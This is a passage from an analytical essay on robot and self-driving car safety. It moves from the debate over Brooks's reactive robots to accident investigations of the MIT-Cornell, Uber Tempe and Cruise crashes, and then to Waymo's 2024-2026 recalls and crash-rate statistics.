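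Some hazards are not yet there for any sensor to detect. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, made this the core of a reply to Brooks. Reacting to the present situation can succeed, Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, argues, only if the agent can perceive enough cues from where it stands and if no action has irreversibly bad effects later. A jigsaw puzzle meets both conditions, because a piece that fits now will not cause trouble ten moves on. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that do not:

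- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the present reach of the senses, including taking precautions;
- understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as in following advice;
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot;
- creative activity, such as much of language use.

The first two matter most for safety. A robot that reacts only to a child's present position will be too late if the child runs faster than the robot can stop. Kirsh's example of making tea is less dramatic but closer to what household robots do. Someone loading a tray has to consider how many items are still to come and whether the stack will survive the walk to the parlour, because a cup that looks stable when it goes on the tray can still fall on the way.

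Kirsh also observes that a child may hold back from hitting a dog because it would hurt the dog, although the child can't see the dog's capacity to feel pain. Allen didn't need to know that dogs feel pain, because it avoided dogs and boxes alike. A robot that pushes boxes out of the way does need to know this, or at least needs a reliable way to tell boxes from dogs. So the case for doing without concepts is strongest for tasks in which the robot should touch nothing.

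Brooks could answer that fast reactions leave more room for error than slow foresight, which is true for many collisions. He also denied that his approach ruled out expectations, and he calls it a misreading that he wanted no representation of the world at all. He rejected the traditional central, symbolic description but allowed individual layers to hold partial models. Toto's map is one such model. Each landmark had its own small part of the network, which predicted what the robot should meet next and passed on directions towards a goal. This makes Brooks's position more defensible, but also less of an alternative to written models. A partial map of an office can be wrong for the same reasons as a complete one, for instance when somebody locks a door.

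### Assumptions inside the layers

Herbert shows how a layer can contain a description of the world without anyone calling it a model. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped, without receiving any message that the robot had lined itself up with a can. The gripper closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. Brooks counts this as an advantage, because a person could hand Herbert a can and the robot would accept it.

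Both rules rely on a default assumption, the first that a halted robot is in front of a can and the second that anything between its fingers is a can. On its own, the first rule would also start the arm if the robot had stopped because a person was in its way, and the second would close the gripper on a child's finger. Allen's lowest layer has a more cautious default, which is to treat every echo as something to keep away from. Whether the default is to act or to keep away affects safety here more than the absence of a central model does.

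Kirsh points out a similar assumption in the cues that reactive robots rely on. A robot might recognize a door by detecting only its top right and bottom left corners. This is quick, and it works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different sort of door. A change in either condition is a distribution shift, even though nobody trained the robot.

Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, goes further in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007). He argues that Brooks's robots contain as much or as little representation as traditional ones, because a number in a register stands for a location only to the programmer, while the machine just processes it. In his view, Brooks gave up central control rather than representation. Müller also disputes that Allen's avoidance "emerged" from its interactions with the world, since the robot's makers designed the repulsive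 forces to produce that behaviour. That seems right, and it means people can check those forces for mistakes, as they can check a planner's operators.

Reviewing the whole robot is harder. Müller cites a standard textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig identify three main problems with designs like Brooks's. Such designs fail when the robot has to combine sensor data over time in complicated ways, their task is difficult to change, and they become hard to understand when many simple parts interact. Genghis had 57 such parts. Brooks himself says it is often hard to attribute a series of actions to a particular behaviour. Shakey's mistake about the pushable box came from a single entry, but after an accident with a layered robot, each rule might look reasonable and the fault might lie in how the rules combine.

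A group at SRI tried to combine a written model with fast reactions. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling wrote a formal description of how the sensors and motors of their robot, Flakey, related to the world. A compiler turned this description into a network of logic gates, so Flakey needed no symbolic model while running. Brooks reports that Flakey worked in unaltered offices near Shakey's old rooms, with programs that were provably correct. He adds that the method may be limited by how valid its models of the sensors and actuators are. This is a practical case of Smith's point about proofs.

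Other researchers put a planner on top of a reactive layer. Brooks dismissed these hybrids as only postponing the limits of reasoning. He expected his own approach to eventually cover human intelligence, but said this was an empirical question. According to Müller, by 2007 robot makers rarely used pure versions of Brooks's design in commercial machines and preferred layered designs in which only the lowest layer was reactive. This is some evidence against Brooks's larger ambition, but industry had adopted the part of his design that does most for safety near moving people.

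### Whether the critiques favour learning

Engineers wrote the layers of Brooks's robots by hand and refined them by trial and error, so the robots are weak support for the view, sometimes expressed, that these critics were early advocates of learned controllers. Brooks distinguished four things that a robot might learn: representations of its world, the calibration of its sensors, the way its behaviours should interact, and entirely new behaviours. His laboratory demonstrated the first three, but an attempt at the fourth, using simulated evolution, failed.

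Genghis, a 35-centimetre robot, learned when to use leg behaviours that its engineers had already written. A switch on its belly gave negative feedback whenever it fell. After about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two, it walked with a regular gait. This was an impressive result for 1990, and the trials were safe because a robot that small can fall many times without hurting anyone.

Agre, Chapman and Suchman are largely neutral on whether learned controllers do better. Their argument concerns how an agent uses a plan, and the common sense this requires could come from data or from a programmer. The argument does imply that a robot following spoken instructions needs a great deal of common sense that the instructions omit. Vision-language-action models may get some of it from web text and images, a source Agre and Chapman did not have when they built Pengi.

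Dreyfus comes closest to favouring learning, because he held that people acquire skills through experience rather than by memorizing facts. In 2007 he complained that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn. But in *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart had warned that a neural network may generalize from its examples in a way that no person would, and that a network restricted by its designers to one context will lack the common sense to adapt to others. A gripper trained on thousands of cans but never on a finger could close on a finger, as Herbert's reflex would.

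## Accident investigations: design assumptions that failed on the road

A self-driving car, unlike Shakey or Herbert, can kill somebody when an assumption in its software fails. Test cars log sensor detections and planned actions several times a second, so investigators can often trace a crash to a particular rule in the program.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless cars shared a closed course in Victorville, California, for the Urban Challenge, a race organized by DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA staff followed each robot in a chase car and could pause the robot by radio. Four and a half hours into the race, MIT's car Talos and Cornell's car Skynet collided at walking pace. The two teams then compared their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the events that led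 to the collision.

1. Skynet starts its turn onto the main circuit. Its tracking software matches some sensor readings to the wrong objects and reports an obstacle that isn't there, so Skynet brakes hard.
2. The phantom obstacle disappears after about two seconds, but the planner has already declared the lane blocked. Its fixed response includes reversing, and Skynet backs up towards the stop line.
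3. Skynet tries the turn again. Small errors in its laser readings make the path look blocked once more, and it stops to wait.
4. Talos arrives from behind. A bug has made the lane in its map three metres too wide, so it drives around Skynet's chase car instead of queuing. It detects no moving vehicle at the intersection and plans a path around Skynet.
5. Skynet's path looks clear again. It moves forward at 1.5 metres per second just as Talos pulls in front of it.

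Both cars came away with minor scrapes and finished the race.

Talos's planner had treated Skynet as a fixed object. The software did not try to recognize cars. It sorted obstacles into static and moving ones, and counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, twice Skynet's speed. It predicted no movement for anything slower. Talos normally kept a gap in front of and behind an obstacle in its lane, but not inside an intersection, where its engineers expected signposts, traffic islands and trees. Both rules assumed by default that an obstacle would stay still, which was false for a car that hesitated in the middle of an intersection.

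Skynet's planner also relied on a false default, ignoring vehicles outside the lane, whose edges it had drawn as straight lines between map points. In this sharp turn, the lines cut off the part of the real road that Talos was passing through. Skynet's reversing was a wrong recovery because it responded to a nonexistent obstacle and kept the car in the intersection until Talos arrived.

MIT had a good reason not to set the speed threshold lower. As Talos drove past a wall, more of the wall came into view, and the software could register this as movement, so a lower threshold would have produced more phantom cars. An earlier version of Talos did classify vehicles, but it once lost track of a car at an intersection, tracked it as a new car when it reappeared, and drove on out of turn. MIT then dropped classification because of the error. As a result, Talos treated a slow car as a fixed object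 in three of the race's seven recorded collisions and close calls. It hit another team's car, Caroline, then hit Skynet ninety minutes later, and later still turned across the path of a third car.

Better perception on Skynet would probably have prevented the collision, because without the phantom obstacle Skynet would have left the intersection before Talos reached it. It is less clear whether better perception on Talos would have done so. When the teams ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded images, it detected Skynet in only a fraction of the frames and also falsely detected cars among the trees. Even a perfect detector would have shown Skynet as a stationary car, and Talos had to drive past parked cars, so it also needed a rule that a car standing in an intersection may start to move.

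Fletcher and colleagues propose that future cars combine a vehicle detector with the motion rule and be allowed to cross lane boundaries in an emergency. Talos braked in the last half second but kept steering towards Skynet's path, partly to stay inside a lane, although the road was one-way and had no oncoming traffic. The parts that failed were hand-designed. Skynet's tracker weighed its readings statistically, but it used a method that engineers had specified, so this case is evidence only about hand-specified models.

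### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the table follows the log in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

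| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
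| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; too late to steer around; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | alarm sounds; software starts a gradual slowdown |

The sensors had thus detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, but the software failed to work out where she was going. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted each classified object's path from its earlier positions and an assigned goal, such as following its lane. Objects classified as "other", however, had no goal, and the software treated them as static.

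Two written rules made it almost impossible for the software to predict Herzberg's path correctly. Under the first, it never gave a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, which is a missing category. It could still have predicted such a path from a person's measured movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The second rule discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Estimating velocity takes at least two positions, so after every change the software had to start again with one. If the new label lasted a moment, the software used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would travel with the traffic in the next lane. The second rule's failure belongs with the stale beliefs, because the system discarded facts that still held.

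A third rule governed emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that needed hard braking. To avoid braking for false alarms, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, a car that began braking at once would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph under this limit, and at a little over 20 mph under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash.

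Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched it off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

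#### The operator and the company

In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up roughly one second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash, and it names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

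The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also notes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer.

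Uber's braking rule therefore assumed that an operator was watching, in addition to what it assumed about the road. Delaying the brakes for a second was reasonable only if someone was watching, yet the software did not warn the operator when the delay began. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg anyway, but a company that relies on one person to stay attentive for hours should expect lapses.

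People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, but the software's model did not include such crossings. Uber's operators met these pedestrians routinely, and the company trained operators for them on a closed course with motorized dummies. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

#### The repairs

Uber changed each of the rules. Its software could now predict that a pedestrian might cross the road anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. The company removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact, and left Volvo's system switched on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

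In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This is good evidence that the repairs work for the same crash, but weaker evidence for other cases, because the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, and the original worry was also about sudden braking at higher speeds.

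The classifier was probably a learned component, since NTSB describes such systems as relying on machine learning. The rules about goals, earlier positions and braking were design decisions. If the classifier had consistently recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian from the start, the software might well have predicted her path in time, so better perception alone could have prevented her death. Keeping her earlier positions could also have prevented it, by showing an object moving steadily across the road, whatever its label. The Volvo system or an attentive operator would probably have prevented it too.

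### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

Five years later, on 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, partly because of what it did after the crash. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) used both to reconstruct the sequence of events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

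A Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when a traffic light changed. A woman began crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of the Nissan, which hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software lost track of her about a second after the first collision and then identified her only intermittently. She re-entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second collision, about six and a half metres ahead of the car. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided her if it had braked at that moment. The software sent the braking command half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

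The software then wrongly registered an impact on the side of the car. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her, but 0.05 seconds later it began to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. When a wheel slipped against her legs, the software treated the slip as a fault in the car's movement and slowed the car to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her as far as 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

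#### A wrong recovery

The pull-over was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, but with a person under the car, the least dangerous action was to stay put. Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped a door. Koopman suggests that the design may have been influenced by the heavy criticism Cruise drew earlier in 2023, when its cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic.

According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, Exponent blamed three errors for the car moving on instead of making an emergency stop. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. The decision to pull over depended on all three parts of this description of the world. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software in effect lost track of her twice,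 once after the Nissan hit her and again after the car had run over what it presumed to be a pedestrian. Uber's software had similarly lost Herzberg's earlier positions, but because a written rule discarded them.

Koopman identifies the prediction of where the woman would walk as the learned part. The software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, so the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in its lane. She did leave the lane in time, but accelerating left less time to react to a surprise, and California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan also showed a possible collision almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The software did not consider collisions between other road users, and predicting her walking more accurately would not have fixed that.

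The software needed only to treat a collision in the next lane as a reason to slow down, which did not require predicting where the pedestrian would land. Exponent accepts that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. Cruise's staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and their objection is reasonable for the exact sequence, which is rare.

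Better perception alone could have prevented the dragging, because the car would presumably not have moved if it had located her underneath. Detecting someone there is hard because the car's body blocks the roof-mounted laser sensors' view of the area close to and beneath it. A side camera did show her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

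A more cautious rule could have prevented the dragging, even with the perception the car already had. The software had braked because it detected an unidentified obstacle in front of the car and presumed that it might be a vulnerable road user, and that presumption was reason enough to wait. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote staff after a collision, and that nobody let it move until they know where every pedestrian is, including under the car. Waiting would hold up traffic after many harmless scrapes, but that seems a minor drawback on a city street with a 25 mph limit.

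#### People and disclosure

The Nissan's driver hit the woman first and fled. The Cruise car had no one inside, and Koopman argues that a safety driver would probably have noticed the run-over and kept the car from moving. The remote staff, who were contractors, saw her on the bonnet in the video, but Cruise first rated the crash as minor based on what they reported. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

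Cruise also mishandled its disclosure of the crash to regulators. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next morning. Cruise's representatives tried to play the full video in those meetings but did not mention the dragging, and in three of them a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The incomplete disclosure delayed regulators in learning about a defect that other cars still had, though it did not cause the woman's injuries.

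Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the collision-detection software as the component to be recalled. Cruise estimated that all 950 units had the defect and dated the first of them to October 2021, so the faulty response may have been on the road for up to two years before a crash exposed it.

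### Evidence that begins with a crash

In Tempe, the NTSB could match each change in Herzberg's classification with a change in her predicted path, which leaves little doubt that discarding her earlier positions mattered. But a single crash does not show how often such a failure occurs. Skynet's software declared a blockage and started its recovery routine ten times during the six-hour race, and one of those led to the collision with Talos. A reader who knew only about the collision would overestimate how dangerous the routine was. Similarly, an investigation of the Cruise crash does not show how often pulling over after a scrape prevented a second collision.

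Choosing which events to study by the harm they caused can also hide a danger. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its test cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Someone reading that list in February 2018 could have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. The list would probably have left out a case where an Uber car failed to slow down for a pedestrian who then stepped out of its way.

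The reports also differ in independence. NTSB had no stake in the outcome, although it relied on data that Uber supplied. Fletcher and colleagues built the cars they were investigating, but two rival teams checked each other's logs. The Cruise material is the weakest of the three because the company commissioned it. Quinn Emanuel did not assess whether the cars were safe. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Statements in them that count against Cruise, such as the one that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking, are therefore more credible than those that excuse it.

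Accident reports also probably overstate the share of failures that come from written rather than learned parts, because investigators can name a faulty rule more easily than they can explain a trained network's mistake. The NTSB could explain exactly why Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, because an engineer had written that rule and the company could describe it. It explained much less about why the classifier took her first for a vehicle and later for a bicycle, observing only that identifying objects is difficult for any such system.

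## Robotaxi fleets, 2024 to 2026: recalls and crash rates

Fleet records can supply crash rates, which accident reports cannot. The largest American robotaxi fleet belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google. In November 2026, Waymo was giving driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the company's own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. The cars have also failed repeatedly in unusual conditions, sometimes after Waymo had repaired the fault.

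### Eight recalls

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, and the report counts as a recall even if the repair is a software update. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them itself, so a recall rarely takes them off the road. The table covers the eight recalls Waymo filed from February 2024 to November 2026.

| Recall | Condition | Known events | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
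| February 2024, 444 cars | pickup truck towed backwards at an angle | 2 | two low-speed collisions, no injuries | new software |
| June 2024, 672 cars | utility pole standing in an alley | 1 | damage to the empty car | new software, road edges added to the map |
| May 2025, 1,212 cars | chains and gates across the road | 16 | 16 collisions, no injuries | new software |
| December 2025, 3,067 cars | stopped school buses | 12 citations | no collisions | new software, but violations continued |
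| May 2026, 3,791 cars | flooded road with a 40 mph limit | 1 | flood swept the empty car away | interim limits based on weather and maps |
| June 2026, 3,871 cars | freeway construction zones | 13 | no collisions listed | new software and operating changes, but similar events followed |
| November 2026, 4,488 cars | closed freeway lanes | 11 | no collisions or injuries | no freeway driving; final repair unfinished |
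| November 2026, 4,488 cars | officer directing traffic by hand | 1 | one collision | new software |

The event counts are minimums. The flood filing lists only a car that drove into water on 20 April 2026, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo got stuck in high water on 4 April. The fleet also grew tenfold over the period, so a rise in events doesn't by itself mean the cars got worse.

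In several cases the software detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. In the flood, the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* adds that the flood carried the car away.

In a similar case, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that such a crash could happen if the perception system gave a pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. A critical blog post, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), takes this to mean that the software correctly classified the object as a utility pole but rated utility poles as safe to hit. The post speculates that somebody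 had set this value by hand for the whole category. If so, it was a false default much like Shakey's entry for the pushable box, except that it applied to every utility pole. But a network trained to estimate damage could have produced the same low score, and the filing doesn't show which method Waymo used.

The towed pickup is a case of unmodelled dynamics. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup being towed backwards with its rearmost wheels turned, which kept it at an angle to the tow truck and partly in the next lane. Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and a Waymo car hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they tend to fail in the same conditions, whereas one human driver's misjudgement of the pickup would not make the next driver more likely to misjudge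 it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions with chains and gates to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection. The freeway cases have the same two explanations, in more detail.

### Construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway works. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

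These faults need different repairs. If the software doesn't recognize the zone, it treats the cones as obstacles with a gap between them, and its description of the road doesn't mark the lane beyond as closed. The car then fails silently, continuing at speed. Better perception would fix this.

Better perception would not fix a planner's wrong priorities. Suppose a planner adds up the penalties for each possible path and takes the path with the lowest total. If the penalty is 50 points for entering a closed lane and 60 for merging close in front of a fast truck, the car enters the closed lane even when it has identified every cone. Whether engineers chose these penalties or training produced them, the ranking is wrong if workers are standing behind the cones. A person might well swerve between cones to avoid a truck, but would then slow down and stop.

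Some of the cars did not slow down. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, police chased the car, which eventually left the highway and entered a residential neighbourhood.

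The June update was meant to correct both faults. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. That is probably the best part of the repair, because it does not require the software to identify the zone with certainty. A car that slows down for a closure that doesn't exist loses some time and may annoy the driver behind, though slowing down on a freeway has its own risks.

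### From the June repair to the freeway ban

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished installing the update on 29 June. In the Bay Area, where the May incidents had happened, it returned only around the start of August, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). Between 1 October and 6 November, the company recorded eight more cars in closed freeway lanes.

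California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two incidents. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were making a "traffic break". In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris further ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). No cones or signs mark the closure, so drivers have to infer it from how the patrol car moves. Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break before encountering one, slowed down and stayed behind.

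On the same day, 6 November, Waymo changed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes both facts from the recall notice. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and after the corrective actions that followed the events of May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

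Waymo had tried three remedies in seven months, and cars entered closed lanes after each of them. The Phoenix cars had missed signs at a ramp, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones on the freeway itself, so the April measures may have worked for ramps. Still, the repeated entries suggest that Waymo was correcting particular ways of getting into a closed lane faster than it was improving the cars' general ability to recognize one.

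The change of 6 November also shows a limit of restricting where a robot works. A company can steer its cars away from closures it knows about or can predict, but to avoid all the others it has to keep the cars off the freeway. This was still the only remedy on 30 November, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo had no final repair. The cars continue to work on city streets. California will lift the ban when the company shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other unusual situations.

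### The officer behind the traffic

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

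Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports Waymo's analysis that the software did not adequately retain an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. This is a type of stale belief in which a system drops a fact that still holds, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Waymo (2024) had described obeying a crossing guard as a common scenario that its cars could handle, which may have been true as long as the guard stayed in view.

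The repair is hard because an order to stop doesn't specify when it ends. If the software discards the order as soon as the officer is out of view, the car will drive into the intersection, but if it keeps the order indefinitely, the car will stay stopped after the police have left. The software has to determine when the order has lapsed, for instance when the officer waves the car on, or visibly leaves and the traffic lights take over again. McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem concerned the same question of which facts continue to hold. A learned controller that receives only the current camera image would have the same difficulty.

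Waymo began sending out the new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It has linked only this one collision to the fault.

### The crash rate

Waymo's best evidence that its cars are safe is a comparison with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter reports the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

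Waymo's researchers have published their method in papers on earlier mileage, such as a 2025 comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. If $C$ is the number of crashes and $M$ the number of miles, the reduction is

$$1 - \frac{C_{\text{Waymo}}/M_{\text{Waymo}}}{C_{\text{human}}/M_{\text{human}}}.$$

The Waymo crash data come from reports the company must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human crash data come from police records for the areas where Waymo operates. The researchers adjust the human crash rate because Waymo drives more in the dense parts of a city, where crashes are more frequent. They also raise it to account for crashes that are never reported to police, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries.

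These adjustments affect the result but are too small to explain it. If the 2026 analysis corrects for unreported crashes in the same way, omitting that correction would reduce the 82% to about 74%. The cars would be no safer than people only if the human rate were more than five times too high. Chance isn't a plausible explanation either. If people have about four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over this distance, and Waymo about 190.

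A better objection is that the comparison uses average human drivers. The police records include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and many who were driving old cars with poor brakes. Waymo's cars could beat that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The average is a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, because it reflects the drivers on its streets, but it is a low standard for an engineer testing whether the software copes with unfamiliar conditions.

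Waymo also did the analysis itself, though part of it has some outside support. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Without each company's mileage, this count mostly shows that Waymo has the most cars.

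The data are too limited to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than average drivers do. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, and numbers that small vary too much by chance for a reliable comparison. The reduction in serious crashes makes it likely that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, but that evidence is indirect.

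### How a low average can hide repeated failures

A crash rate is an average weighted by miles. If a share $p$ of all miles is unusual, and the crash rate is $r_u$ there and $r_o$ in ordinary conditions, the overall rate is

$$r = (1-p)\,r_o + p\,r_u.$$

A robotaxi can be very dangerous in rare conditions with little effect on its overall crash rate. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles in all conditions, and a robotaxi has 0.7 in ordinary conditions but is 100 times as dangerous as a person in unexpected road closures, which make up one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate would be 0.74, which is 81.5% lower than the human rate instead of 82.5% lower. Over 270 million miles, the closures would account for about 11 of its 200 injury crashes.

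Waymo's actual closed-lane events had even less effect on its injury rate, because nobody was hurt in them. That is partly luck, since eleven entries without an injury are statistically compatible with an injury risk of almost one in four per entry. The rate also includes crashes in which the car may have driven well. On 23 January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing between intersections in a school zone. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the injury rate includes a crash in which the software reduced the harm, but omits three cars driving into a construction site.

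The average also combines different software versions and different kinds of road. Waymo changes its software several times a year, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. A good record on city streets is also weak evidence about freeway construction zones. Waymo began driverless rides on California freeways only in November 2025 (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026), and the data end before the closures of October and November 2026.

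The average still matters because most injuries happen in ordinary traffic, when someone runs a red light or looks away. A car that prevents most of these injuries probably does more good than its failures at closures have done harm. But that balance could change quickly. If seven cars can make the same mistake on one day, a single gap in the software could cause several serious crashes before anyone turns the fleet off.

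### Which parts are learned

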